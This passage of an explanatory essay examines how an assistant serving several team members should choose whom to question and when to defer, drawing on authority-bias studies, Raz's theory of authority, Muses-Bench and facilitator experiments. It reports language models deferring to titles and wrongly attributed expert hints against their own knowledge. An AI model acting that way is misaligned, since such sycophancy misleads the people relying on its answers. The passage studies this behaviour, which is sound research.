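In one attempt to control the effect, Vijjini and colleagues told the models to show no authority bias. For GPT-5, the gap in persuasion fell from 2.5 points to 0.2 because hardly anyone could persuade the model any more. Lower-ranking speakers succeeded 1.6% of the time and higher-ranking ones 1.8%, a relative advantage of about 13%, which is nearly as large as the earlier 16%. A similar instruction in Ruth's channel might make the assistant ignore everyone about equally, which wouldn't help Lena.

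These results are hard to apply mainly because the model was playing a role. When it played a teacher and deferred to a principal, it may simply have been portraying a teacher convincingly. The assistant in Ruth's channel has no rank to portray, and it deals with several people at once.

In other experiments, the model does not have to play a subordinate. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) tested three small models on medical exam questions after giving them a hint that named a wrong answer. On questions the models could otherwise answer, accuracy fell to between 15% and 34% when the hint was attributed to a board-certified physician, but the same hint attributed to a first-year student barely lowered it.

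In *Belief in Authority*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) had two agents discuss which of two texts was better. They labelled one agent a member of the general public and gave the other a title. With GPT-4o on one of two datasets, titles of formal position, such as judge or management, raised the untitled agent's agreement by about 2 percentage points by the fourth turn, while titles that suggest expertise or personal respect raised it by about 8.

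A physician's title is good evidence of medical knowledge, and trusting it is a mistake only when it overrides what the model already knows. The title "director" is weak evidence of knowledge about backups. If labels of expertise influence models more than labels of rank do, telling the assistant that Sam "runs the backup" might offset some of Ruth's advantage, whereas calling Sam a "contractor" would not. Choi and colleagues studied debates between agents, so this remains a suggestion to test.

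Mentions of rank in a message can also influence an assistant. Laddha and colleagues cite a finding by Geng and others that phrases such as "CEO requires" in a user's message influenced models more than the system role did. A merged group chat contains many such cues, in job titles, signatures and remarks like "the director wants this done".

### From deference to the choice of addressee

Trust in a title could influence whom an assistant asks through its estimate of how reliable each person is. Go back to the backup, and let the assistant have the correct reply rates: 50% for Sam and 90% for Ruth. Asking Sam is worth 20. If Ruth is right with probability $r$, and $r$ is high enough for her answer to affect the booking, asking her is worth

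$$0.9\,(100r-60).$$

At her true reliability of 70%, this is 9. It passes 20 once $r$ exceeds about 82%. An assistant that believes a director is right 83% of the time about backups will therefore ask Ruth first, even though it knows exactly how often she and Sam reply. Trial questions to Sam would not correct this error if the assistant recorded only whether he replied. It would also have to compare each person's answers with what turned out to be true.

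Favouring some members can do damage that does not show in the result. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) is a framework for finding failures in companies where several AI agents share the work. It lists authority bias among thirteen risks and places it in review and sign-off, where an agent should judge a claim by the evidence for it. Researchers can run the same simulated workflow under different conditions, such as changing who has authority over whom. They record separately whether an agent skipped a check, whether the interaction led to a violation of one of the organisation's requirements, and whether a later step stopped the error.

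In Ruth's channel, the skipped check would be asking Sam about the backup after Ruth said it was on Saturday. If Ruth is right, the booking works out and nobody notices the omission. Counting failed migrations would not reveal it, but a record of each step would show that the assistant accepted a factual claim from someone with no special knowledge of the backup schedule.

None of these experiments measured whom an assistant chooses to question. Vijjini and colleagues measured persuasion and compliance, Joswin and colleagues measured accuracy, and Choi and colleagues measured agreement. EAIR's authority bias category concerns checking claims. The meeting task in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, Muses-Bench, comes closer because the assistant has to ask several people when they are available, but its scores reflect only whether the chosen time works and how many turns it took.

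Deference could reduce the number of questions that a senior person receives. An assistant that trusts Ruth may ask her more often because it expects good answers. Or it may treat her first statement as settled and ask nobody. In that case, a count of questions per person would show no preference for Ruth, even though her word alone had decided when the migration runs.

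## When to ask the person in charge

There are good reasons to ask Ruth, though an assistant may ask her too often because it trusts her title too much. A deference rule gives the question, or the final word, to the person with the most authority. It is easy to write and check, and most workplaces already follow some version of it. Four arguments support it, though none covers every question about the migration.

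Ruth is responsible for the result. If the service is still down on Monday morning, her superiors will ask her why, and it would be unfair to hold her to a slot that somebody else picked. That is a good reason to give her the final say over the slot, but the assistant should still ask Sam when the backup runs. Ruth will take the blame for a clash, so she should want Sam's answer more than anyone.

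Ruth may also know things the others don't, such as that a large customer is launching a product on Monday or that the lease on the old machines ends this month. The assistant can learn this only from her, so it should ask her. Her position as director gives her knowledge of deadlines and budgets, but in the earlier example she was right about the backup only 70% of the time.

A single decision-maker also gives one clear answer. If Omar warns his customers about Saturday while Lena prepares for Sunday, the team is worse off than if both had planned for the same day. Somebody has to settle the matter, even if the choice is slightly worse than the best one. But that person doesn't have to be the most senior. Omar could settle it equally well if everyone accepted his choice.

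Finally, the organisation gave Ruth the decision, and an assistant that ignores this overrules an arrangement it had no part in making. This argument applies only to the decisions Ruth was assigned, which may include the migration date but not Lena's working hours.

### Raz on legitimate authority

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered a test for when people should defer. His normal justification thesis says that a person normally has legitimate authority over others if they would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following that person's directives than by judging those reasons themselves. On this view, authority is a service to the people under it. Rank can help someone provide that service, but it doesn't prove that they do.

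Raz gives the example of two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator. The arbitrator should base the ruling on the reasons that bear on the dispute, and the two people then follow the ruling instead of weighing those reasons again. If they weighed the ruling alongside the original reasons, they would count the same reasons twice.

Both halves matter for an assistant. An arbitrator who hears neither party can't base a ruling on their reasons, except by luck. Likewise, Ruth's choice of slot has a better claim to be final if she hears from Sam, Omar and Lena first. Once she has heard them and chosen, the assistant should reopen the matter if Sam writes that the backup has moved, since Ruth could not have taken that into account, but not if Lena repeats an objection that Ruth has already considered.

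The test also has to be applied separately to each person and each matter. Raz's example is a pharmacologist, who may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs even if most other people are. Sam is in a similar position with the backup, because he would do worse by taking Ruth's word for the schedule than by relying on what he knows. On the date, all four probably do better by accepting one person's choice, and Ruth is well placed to make it.

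Lena's weekend is a harder case. Raz later added a condition, in "The Problem of Authority" (2006), that authority extends only to matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. It seems to be up to Lena how she spends her weekend, unless she agreed to work that shift when she took the job. An assistant can't tell this from Ruth's title, so it needs to know what Lena agreed to.

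The philosopher Stephen Darwall objected that a person doesn't gain a right to command others just because they would do better by following that person's advice. A saver might do best by following a financial expert to the letter, but the expert still can't order the saver to. Likewise, in Ruth's channel, Sam's answer should settle when the backup runs, but it doesn't give Sam the right to pick the slot. That right has to come from the company's assignment, and Raz's test then helps to judge how far the others should defer to it.

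### What subordinates keep from their superiors

A manager's answer depends on what other people have told her, and they may have told her less than they know. Researchers call this employee silence. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% remembered at least one occasion when they felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior. A common reason was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer. The 85% figure doesn't measure how often employees stay silent, since one incident in a whole career was enough to count.

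In *Upward Communication in Industrial Hierarchies*, William Read (1962) compared managers' views of their own work problems with their superiors' views of those problems. Their views agreed less when the manager strongly wanted promotion. This correlation can't prove that ambition caused the gap, but it is consistent with the idea that people hide difficulties from those who control their careers.

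An approachable boss may not be enough to prevent this. *Implicit Voice Theories*, by James Detert and Amy Edmondson (2011), found that employees hold unspoken rules about speaking up, such as not raising a problem without solid data or a solution. People can bring these rules from earlier jobs and from what they have learned about authority in general. If Sam suspects a clash but hasn't checked the schedule, he may say nothing to Ruth, even if she would have taken the news kindly.

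The order of the questions matters for the same reason. If the assistant asks Ruth first and she replies "Sunday night", Sam can report the backup only by contradicting the director. If it asks Sam first, he only has to answer a question about a schedule. None of these studies tested an assistant that asks the questions, so this is an inference from how people behave with human superiors.

Asking Sam for one fact takes one message and leaves Ruth responsible for the slot. A defender of the deference rule can object that consulting everyone is slow and blurs responsibility, but that objection applies to waiting for everyone or sharing out the decision, not to asking Sam. If each of the four people independently answers within an hour 80% of the time, all four do so only 41% of the time. And if the assistant books the most popular slot, nobody in particular has chosen it, so nobody can explain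 the choice when it goes wrong.

### How Muses-Bench treats authority

The three tasks in Muses-Bench, a benchmark on which Yang and colleagues tested 26 language models, reflect two views of authority. All three are special cases of the weighted objective introduced earlier, but they differ in the weights $w_i$ on users' interests and in the policy that limits the assistant's actions.

In the instruction task, two to ten invented users give instructions to one assistant, and each user has an authority level from 1 to 10. Executives have levels 9 and 10, managers 6, senior specialists 4, junior ones 2 and interns 1. For example, a chief executive might order a halt to the development of a new model while an engineer asks to continue it and post updates on a personal blog. The weights are lexicographic, so one request from level 6 outweighs any number of conflicting requests from level 4.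 The assistant should still carry out lower-ranked requests that don't conflict with any others.

One part of this task, with 304 scenarios, tests whether the model accepts the right requests. If $A$ is the set it accepts and $V$ the set that the answer key marks as valid, the score is

$$F_1=\frac{2\,|A\cap V|}{|A|+|V|}.$$

A model that accepts four of five valid requests and one invalid request scores 0.8, or 80 on the scale below. Another part uses 1,298 scenarios to test whether the model carries out the instructions it should follow. Programs check simple requirements, such as whether a report stays under 100 words.

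The second task is about access to restricted information, such as a salary database. A list names who may see each resource, regardless of rank. This is closer to Raz's view, because a person has a right over a particular matter, and a high position elsewhere adds nothing to it. Models have difficulty both protecting information and sharing it with the right people. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for keeping information from unauthorised users, but only 60.4 for giving authorised users what they asked for.

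In the third task, the assistant schedules a meeting. Everyone's interests have equal weight, and a time is valid only if every required attendee can make it. An intern who must attend can therefore rule out a time that suits the chief executive. The assistant is given everyone's availability at the start in half of the 216 scenarios and has to ask for some of it in the rest.

Six of the more recent models scored as follows, on scales from 0 to 100:

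| Model | Selecting requests | Carrying them out | Finding a valid meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 64.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 68.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87.1 | 86.6 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 75.6 | 92.2 | 73.1 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the best of all 26 models at applying the ranking but the worst of these six at finding a time that worked for everyone. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI, was the best at scheduling but still failed in a fifth of the cases. Its success rate fell from 85.2% to 75.0% when it had to ask for some of the availability information.

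The models also carried out instructions less accurately when users disagreed. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 91.2% for GLM-5.3, from 94.2% to 86.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 86% to 62% for the older Claude Haiku 4.5. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that models struggle to settle conflicts between users, but their control experiments suggest that some of the drop may occur because the conflict scenarios contain harder requests. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the top-ranked users' requests from those scenarios with no other user present, it satisfied only 66.5% of the requirements, compared with 87.3% on single requests from the scenarios without conflict. For Qwen3-30B, however, removing the other users raised accuracy on the conflict scenarios by 11 points, so the conflict itself probably caused that model's drop.

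### What the benchmark counts as correct

A high selection score shows that a model applies the ranking it was given, but not that the ranking was a good one, because obeying rank counts as correct in the answer key. The correct answers also depend on an overall objective, such as the company's security. But the model must return a list of accepted and refused requests, so it can't first ask the engineer what problems halting the work would cause, and it would get no credit for wanting to ask.

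Yang and colleagues call the fixed hierarchy "a benchmark parameter, not a recommendation", and warn that encoding seniority alone could reinforce imbalances of power in an organisation. In a real product, they want authority to come from an explicit policy that people can inspect, based on ownership, delegation or consent. They also want users to be able to contest the assistant's decisions.

One experiment tested whether models can follow authority that does not match seniority. Its 368 scenarios gave the highest authority level to the person with the most junior title and told the model that authority followed ownership of the task. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-30B did about as well as when titles and authority levels agreed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 6.7 points lower, which suggests that it partly relied on titles. A team could make Sam the owner of the migration and some models would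 follow Sam's authority, but the team should test its own model first.

In another control, Yang and colleagues reran the meeting task with a single organiser, who answered from all the participants' calendars. The four models' success rates rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. GPT-5.2 went from 63.0% to 94.4% when it had everyone's availability from the start. The number of turns changed little and sometimes rose, so the benefit came mainly from having fewer people to keep track of. A simulation can't show how long real colleagues would take to reply.

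This is the best evidence here for sending questions to one person, but the organiser had all the calendars and reported them faithfully. Employee silence is a reason to doubt that Ruth is like that organiser. She would be if someone first collected the facts for her, which an assistant can do. The absolute figures also depend on the language model that plays the users. When Yang and colleagues replaced it with a weaker one, meeting success fell by 3 to 28 points.

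### Fixing authority outside the model

If a team wants the assistant to respect authority, it has to decide where to record it. An assistant that infers authority from the conversation may believe Lena when she writes "Ruth has put me in charge". Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, describe software that surrounds a language model and holds this information for it. Four parts work in turn:

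- The Gatekeeper, an ordinary program, reads each user's authority level and permissions from a declared policy before the model runs.
- The Mediator, a call to a language model, writes a plan for each user. It receives the authority levels as fixed data and has instructions not to change them.
- The Workers, one for each user, write the replies. Each Worker sees only its own user's request and plan.
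- The ComplianceChecker, another ordinary program, checks the replies and blocks forbidden disclosures. In the instruction task, it reports unmet requirements so that the system can revise the reply.

When requests conflict, the Mediator marks the highest-ranked users' requests "follow". It marks a lower-ranked user's request "partial_follow" if it is compatible with those requests, and "defer" if it isn't. In the prompt's example, a level 10 user wants a letter to end with "Yours sincerely" and a level 4 user wants "Best regards". The letter can't end with both, so the Mediator marks the level 4 user's request "defer". A third user wants at least three bullet points, which the letter can also include, so the Mediator marks that request "partial_follow".

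In the conflict scenarios of Muses-Bench, Fan and colleagues' system raised accuracy from 87% to 97% with DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 31% to 78% with the small model GPT-4.1 nano. Revising replies after failed checks accounted for 4.8 points of the first gain and 6.5 points of the second. The same checks determined the score, so that part of the gain is unlikely to carry over to tasks without such mechanical checks.

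The conflict tests also count only replies to the highest-ranked users. The small rise in average accuracy per user that Fan and colleagues report therefore can't establish their conclusion that the Mediator serves compatible requests from subordinates. In all eight conflict results, the per-user average is between 17.6% and 18.7% of the authority-weighted accuracy, as one would expect if every lower-ranked user counted as zero.

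In Ruth's channel, the system would follow Ruth's "book Sunday night" and partly follow Omar's "give my customers two days' notice". It would defer Lena's "make it Saturday" and might also defer Sam's "don't do it on Sunday, the backup is running", since both conflict with Ruth's request. The labels were designed for competing instructions, but Sam's message is a fact phrased as an instruction. An assistant needs to separate facts from instructions before it ranks anything, and take the fact to Ruth whatever Sam's level is.

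Keeping authority outside the model is still a sound idea, because nobody can then gain authority by sounding confident. But it works only as well as the written policy. Fan and colleagues used simulated users with clear levels, and acknowledge that real organisations have ambiguous delegation and informal authority. Giving each person a single level also repeats the mistake of treating authority as status. Ruth's team would be better served by a table with one row for each matter, which could name Ruth for the date, whoever owns the backup for changes to its schedule, and Lena for any work that needs her consent.

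### Developers' rules for several users

AI companies publish rules about whose instructions their models should follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out a chain of command for reconciling instructions that conflict. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that instructions can come from OpenAI, developers and users, and that each has an authority level. The model should give priority to the higher level in a conflict.

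These levels separate the companies behind a product from its users. They don't rank one user above another, so Ruth, Omar, Lena and Sam would all be on the same level unless the developer added a rule. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, explains that within a level, explicit instructions should beat implicit ones, and then later ones should beat earlier ones. This makes sense when one person changes their mind. If a product applied it to a group, whoever wrote last would win, and Lena could replace Ruth's slot until Ruth wrote again.

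Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, also starts from three kinds of principal, meaning those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it acts. They are Anthropic, operators (companies or people that build services on Claude) and users. Their order is not strict, and an operator can extend more trust to a user, but the order doesn't rank Ruth against Lena.

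Two of Anthropic's other distinctions are more useful here. Claude should respect a user's right to decide matters "within their own life and purview", a limited authority much like the one Raz describes. The migration date is within Ruth's purview, and Lena's free time is part of her own life. Anthropic also distinguishes principals from people whose interests Claude should consider without taking instructions from them. Omar's customers are in the second group. They can't choose the slot, but the assistant still has a reason to find out how an outage would affect them.

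OpenAI expects a model that works on its own to fill in some missing details while limiting side effects, and Anthropic wants Claude to ask for clarification when something is genuinely ambiguous. Neither instruction covers whom to ask when several users are present, so a designer who relies on them alone will leave that choice to the model.

### A rule for deferring

The arguments for deference and those for consultation are compatible if the assistant asks different people different things. It should defer on matters within a person's authority, and ask others about facts and effects before that person decides. In practice, this takes four steps:

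1. Find out who has the right to decide the matter, from a written policy or an explicit delegation. If there is neither, ask who decides instead of going by job titles.
2. If the instruction is unclear, ask the person who gave it what they meant, and make it easy for them to say that they hadn't decided.
3. Ask whoever knows about the facts that could change the decision, and ask the people affected what each option would mean for them.
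4. Give the answers to the person with authority, ask for one decision, and treat it as settled unless new information arrives.

For the migration, the assistant would first ask Ruth, "Did you have particular hours in mind, or is the slot still open?" If it is open, the assistant would ask Sam when the backup runs, Omar how each slot would affect his customers, and Lena which shifts she can work. It can send all three questions at once, with a deadline. Then it would write to Ruth: "The backup runs on Sunday night. Omar's customers would notice an outage on Saturday afternoon, but not in the morning. Lena can work either day. Which slot do you want?"

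If Ruth did have particular hours in mind and answers "Sunday night", the assistant knows what she meant but not whether the migration can overlap with the backup. It should check with Sam before it books anything, and tell Ruth if there is a clash, because she may have given the instruction believing there was none.

A small matter that the team can easily undo, such as the name of a calendar entry, doesn't need the full procedure. When time is short, the assistant should ask the question whose answer could prevent the most damage. Ruth has already decided on the weekend, so if the assistant can ask only one question, it can ask Sam about the backup, book a slot that avoids the backup and tell Ruth at once so that she can change the booking. This works only if the booking doesn't commit anyone to work that they have a right to refuse.

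Ruth may still choose Sunday night after hearing everything, perhaps because of a launch that only she knows about. If Sam can move the backup, the assistant should book the slot even if it would have picked another. Any consent that Lena's contract requires still has to come from Lena.

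## Giving every member an equal chance to be asked

The procedure for deferring to Ruth covers only the gaps that the assistant has noticed. The assistant asks Sam because it knows that the backup matters. If Lena has heard that the office will lose power on Saturday, the procedure gives the assistant no reason to ask her. An equal-voice rule might lead the assistant to ask Lena, because it gives every participant the same chance to be asked or heard, regardless of their title or what the assistant believes they know.

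### Four equal-voice rules

Suppose the thread about the migration has ten messages. Ruth wrote five, Omar four, Lena one and Sam none. The assistant is trying to find out whether anything could go wrong at the weekend, and any of the four might know.

In a fixed round, the assistant puts each new question to the next person on a list of members. If the list is alphabetical, it asks Lena, Omar, Ruth and then Sam, however much each has written. It has to remember whom it asked last from one thread to the next. If it started again at the top of the list for every thread, and most threads needed only one question, Lena would get most of the questions.

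With a lottery, the assistant draws a name at random, so each person in a group of four has a 25% chance of getting any given question. Each person's share evens out over hundreds of questions but not over a few. Over twelve questions, each person gets three on average, but there is a 12.5% chance that at least one person gets none. The assistant can avoid this by drawing names without replacement until everyone has had a question, and then starting again.

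Under least-heard-first, the assistant asks whoever has written the fewest messages, in this case Sam. If two people are tied, it asks the one it questioned less recently. If Sam replies once, he and Lena have one message each, so Lena is next. Unless Ruth or Omar writes again, Lena and Sam will get the first seven questions, until both have caught up with Omar. If Sam doesn't reply, his count stays at zero and the assistant keeps asking him. This is the reverse of the earlier loop, in which it gave up on him after a few missed deadlines. A designer can prevent the repeated asking by adding each question to the count of the person asked, even if they don't answer.

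A threshold prompt works differently, because the assistant asks a question that it would not otherwise have asked. If member $i$ has written $m_i$ of the $M$ messages in a group of $n$ people, the assistant prompts that person when

$$\frac{m_i}{M}<\frac{\theta}{n}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the fraction of an equal share that the designer treats as the minimum. With $\theta = 0.5$ and four people, the threshold is 12.5%. Sam has 0% of the messages and Lena 10%, so both qualify. The designer also needs a minimum conversation length, such as eight messages, because three of the four people are always below the threshold after the first message.

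The table shows what happens if the assistant asks up to four questions, one at a time, and each person replies with one message while the others stay silent.

| Rule | Order of questions | Messages afterwards (Ruth, Omar, Lena, Sam) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed round | Lena, Omar, Ruth, Sam | 6, 5, 2, 1 |
| Lottery | Random | 6, 5, 2, 1 on average |
| Least-heard-first | Sam, Lena, Sam, Lena | 5, 4, 3, 2 |
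| Threshold prompt | Sam, Lena, Sam, then nobody | 5, 4, 2, 2 |

A fixed round gives everyone the same number of questions, and a lottery does so on average, so both leave Ruth five messages ahead of Sam. Least-heard-first narrows that gap, but the assistant has to stop questioning Ruth and Omar for a while. A threshold prompt guarantees a minimum, after which the assistant doesn't intervene. Each method uses a different meaning of "equal", and a designer has to choose which one to apply.

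The facilitator that Córdova and colleagues tested used a looser version of the threshold prompt. After each new message, GPT-5 rated from 0 to 100 how much the group needed a nudge for a quiet member. Its instructions were to raise the rating if someone had written nothing in the last eight to ten lines, and to lower it if the discussion had only just started or a nudge had appeared in the last five messages. The facilitator sent the nudge if the rating exceeded 70 and no other kind of message rated higher. Looking at recent lines catches someone who wrote a lot at the start and then dropped out, whom a count of the whole thread could miss.

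These counts don't show why a person is quiet. Sam may have nothing to add, agree with Omar or be on a train. A prompt should therefore be easy to decline: "Sam, do you know of any problem with this weekend? A 'no' is fine." The assistant should treat "no", or a thumbs-up on somebody else's message, as a contribution and leave him alone for the rest of the thread unless something new comes up. The rule only requires that he get a chance to speak. But his "no" is weak evidence that there is no problem, since employees often keep bad news from a superior who can read the reply. He may answer differently if asked privately.

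### Reasons for asking evenly

When the assistant can't tell who holds a missing fact, asking each member in turn is a good way to find it. Suppose exactly one of the four people knows about the power cut, and each is equally likely to be the one. A fixed round reaches that person after 2.5 questions on average and never needs more than four. A lottery takes four questions on average and has a 32% chance of not reaching them in the first four draws.

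This works only if the question is open enough. Lena can't answer "When does the backup run?", but "Do you know of anything that would rule out Saturday or Sunday?" lets her mention the power cut. If the assistant already knows who has the fact, an equal-voice rule wastes questions. An alphabetical round would ask Lena, Omar and Ruth about the backup before Sam. Asking the least-heard member first would pick Sam, but only because Sam happens to be the quietest.

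Another argument for asking everyone is that people find it fairer, even if their answers change nothing. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley describe an experiment in which an experimenter set students a work goal. Students rated the procedure as fairest when they could give their opinion before the goal was final, but those who could give it only afterwards, too late to affect the goal, still rated the procedure as fairer than those who had no chance to speak. People seem to value being heard for its own sake. Unfortunately, an assistant could therefore make a group feel fairly treated even if it ignored the opinions it collected.

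Equal-voice rules are also easy to check, because anyone in the channel can see whether the assistant has asked Sam yet. An assistant that draws lots doesn't have to estimate how well informed Ruth is, so overrating directors can't affect whom it picks, though it can still affect whether it asks anything at all.

A bolder claim is that groups perform better when their members take turns speaking more evenly. It comes largely from *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, in which Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010) gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, a range of tasks such as puzzles and brainstorming. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, so the researchers gave each group a single score for its general ability. Among the groups that wore badges recording who was speaking, those with more uneven speaking turns had lower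 scores (a correlation of −0.41). But when the researchers analysed turn-taking together with the proportion of women and the members' skill at reading emotions, only skill at reading emotions was a statistically significant predictor of a group's score.

People who already work well together may take more equal turns as a result, so the correlation doesn't show that evening out the turns would improve a group. Later studies have also disagreed. In *Smart Groups of Smart People* (2017), Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found no support for the link with turn-taking in three studies of 312 people. Members' individual intelligence explained most of the differences between groups. In *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* (2021), Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues analysed 1,356 groups. They again found a general group ability, and the way members worked together predicted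 it better than individual skill did. This supports paying attention to how groups collaborate, but it is a much broader finding than one about even turns.

### Getting quiet members to speak

Experiments in which a facilitator prompts people give better evidence than correlations. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,475 people for a hidden-profile task. They formed 281 groups of five and gave each group ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Each city had ten facts, with a good fact counting as 1 and a bad one as −1. On the full set of facts, Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But each member saw only some of the facts, and Myloria scored highest on every member's own list.

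The researchers randomly assigned the groups to four conditions. Some groups had no help, some saw a single message encouraging everyone to share what they knew, some had a sixth participant as facilitator, and some had GPT-4o as facilitator. The human and GPT-4o facilitators had instructions to make sure everyone was heard and to keep track of pros and cons, and neither had any facts about the cities. GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it.

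GPT-4o singled people out far more often than the human facilitators did. In an average discussion, 68% of its messages addressed a particular member, compared with 25% of the human facilitators' messages. Nearly a quarter of the human facilitators never addressed anyone individually.

Groups with GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without help, and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. The extra facts seem to have come from the quietest people. The member who contributed the fewest new facts contributed 0.4 more on average, while there was no detectable change for the member who contributed the most. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the groups with GPT-4o, compared with 39% of those without help.

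The decisions were no better, though. Only 23% of the groups with GPT-4o chose Eldoron, compared with 31% of those without help. This difference could easily be due to chance. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 23 percentage points worse to 7 points better, so a large benefit is unlikely.

Missing facts explain only part of this. If the groups with GPT-4o had simply added up the good and bad facts their members mentioned, 63% of the groups would have chosen Eldoron. Instead, the choice between the two leading cities depended almost twice as strongly on what members said about Myloria as on what they said about Eldoron. Alsobay and colleagues can't identify the cause, but they suggest that people kept favouring the city they liked at the start.

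This is a serious problem for equal-voice rules. They can make Lena more likely to speak, but they don't determine whether what she says changes what the group does. And these groups didn't even have a director whose opinion might count for more than hers.

Some participants also disliked being asked. GPT-4o got a higher rating than the human facilitators for drawing out information, but participants found it more distracting, and one said it "made me feel a bit pressured". The length of its messages may have contributed, since they averaged 79 words and the human facilitators' averaged nine. A shorter prompt would take less time to read, but it would still single somebody out to answer.

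### Why another hidden-profile experiment found better decisions

Córdova and colleagues found a more encouraging result among 138 groups doing a hiring task. A facilitator raised the share of groups that agreed on the right candidate from 32.6% to 56.5%, whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member separately.

The evidence suggests that the nudges for quiet members were not what helped. Everyone in the groups with a shared facilitator saw at least one summary of the discussion, and 76% saw a message arguing against an emerging consensus, but only 59% saw a nudge. When the facilitator wrote to members separately, only 22% received a nudge, yet exactly as many groups chose correctly as with a shared facilitator. Facilitation also didn't make the members' contributions more even. The inequality in how many words people wrote was similar in all conditions and fairly low, about the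 same as in a group whose members write 48%, 32% and 20% of the words.

The experiment therefore shows that a package of interventions improved decisions, but not whether equal participation contributed. It also differed from the cities experiment in several ways that could explain the different outcomes.

| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the start | The facts given to all five members favoured the same wrong city | The facts given to each member favoured a different candidate, one of them the right one |
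| How to pick the best option | Members weighed the facts as they saw fit | The candidate with the most "exceptional" ratings was correct |
| Payment | Flat fee | Bonus if all three chose correctly |
| What counted as success | A majority reported the right city | All three voted for the right candidate |
| Facilitator | GPT-4o, every 90 seconds | GPT-5, when it judged that a message would help |
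| What the facilitator knew | Nothing about who held which facts | Which attributes members held, but not the ratings |

Members' initial preferences probably matter. If all five people start with the same wrong favourite, a new fact has to overturn their agreement. When three people start with three different favourites, they have to compare facts to reach any agreement, and one of them already has a reason to argue for the right answer. Córdova and colleagues acknowledge that giving everyone the same wrong favourite would have made their task harder. Their scoring rule also made the task easier, because members who had shared the ratings only needed to count them.

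Some of the gain may be due to how success was defined. A group without a facilitator counted as a failure if two members chose the right candidate and one held out. Groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously, so part of the improvement may have come from persuading the last person rather than finding the right answer. This could hardly have happened in the city experiment, where a majority was enough and about 90% of the groups were unanimous.

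The last row of the table matters most for choosing an addressee. The shared facilitator's instructions listed who had information about each attribute, such as teaching for one member and funding for another, so when it nudged someone, it could ask about a subject that person knew about. This is closer to asking Sam about the backup than to asking him because he has been quiet. GPT-4o had to invite people to speak without knowing what they could contribute. No experiment has varied these differences one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

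### Feeling included and being included

Groups can also feel more inclusive without becoming more equal. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three were asked to divide a total of $7,200 in real donations among charities. Each group held three discussions of up to five minutes, and after each one, every member proposed a split. Groups whose members agreed more had more influence on where the money went.

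In the larger of the two studies, 225 groups each held three discussions in random order: one without a facilitator, one with a facilitator that summarised what people had said, and one with a facilitator that looked for problems such as people agreeing too quickly or taking little part. Both facilitators used the model Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Most participants preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. This was the most common reason overall, given by 90 of those who preferred the summarising facilitator and 106 of those who preferred the other one. Within each group it was the second most common reason, behind structure for the summarising facilitator and good questions for the other.

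The transcripts don't support this. Parisi and colleagues measured participation inequality as the variance in the number of turns the three members took. It was 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with the facilitator that summarised and 2.14 with the one that looked for problems, and these differences are well within the margin of error. The members took slightly fewer turns in total when a facilitator was present, 14 instead of 15. The summarising facilitator wrote more words than the three members combined.

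Perhaps people felt included because the facilitator acknowledged what they said, which would fit with Lind, Kanfer and Earley's finding that people value being heard even when it changes nothing. But neither facilitator followed an equal-voice rule. The one that looked for problems intervened most often because people had agreed too soon or given reasons without engaging with one another. The study shows that members' praise is a poor measure of equality, but it doesn't show that prompting quiet members fails to even out participation.

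Alsobay and colleagues found almost the opposite pattern. More groups heard from every member when GPT-4o was present, but groups with GPT-4o rated their ability to contribute and to influence the decision no higher than other groups did. Those ratings were already high, so they had little room to improve. Still, felt and measured inclusion didn't match in either experiment, so a designer can't substitute one for the other.

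Parisi and colleagues also found that the facilitators affected where the money went. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less of the budget with the facilitator that looked for problems than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. The researchers had not planned this analysis and compared nine charities, but chance alone would rarely produce differences this large. From reading the transcripts, they suspect that the facilitators repeated unusual proposals and made them look more established than they were, but they did not test this.

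If it is right, it complicates efforts to improve uptake. An assistant that repeats Lena's preference gives it more weight, which a designer may want when the others have ignored her. But repeating Omar's passing suggestion of "Saturday at noon" could turn it into the group's working plan. The assistant should at least apply the same rule to everyone, such as mentioning each person's answer once, in similar detail, and saying who gave it.

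### What a facilitator learned about asking

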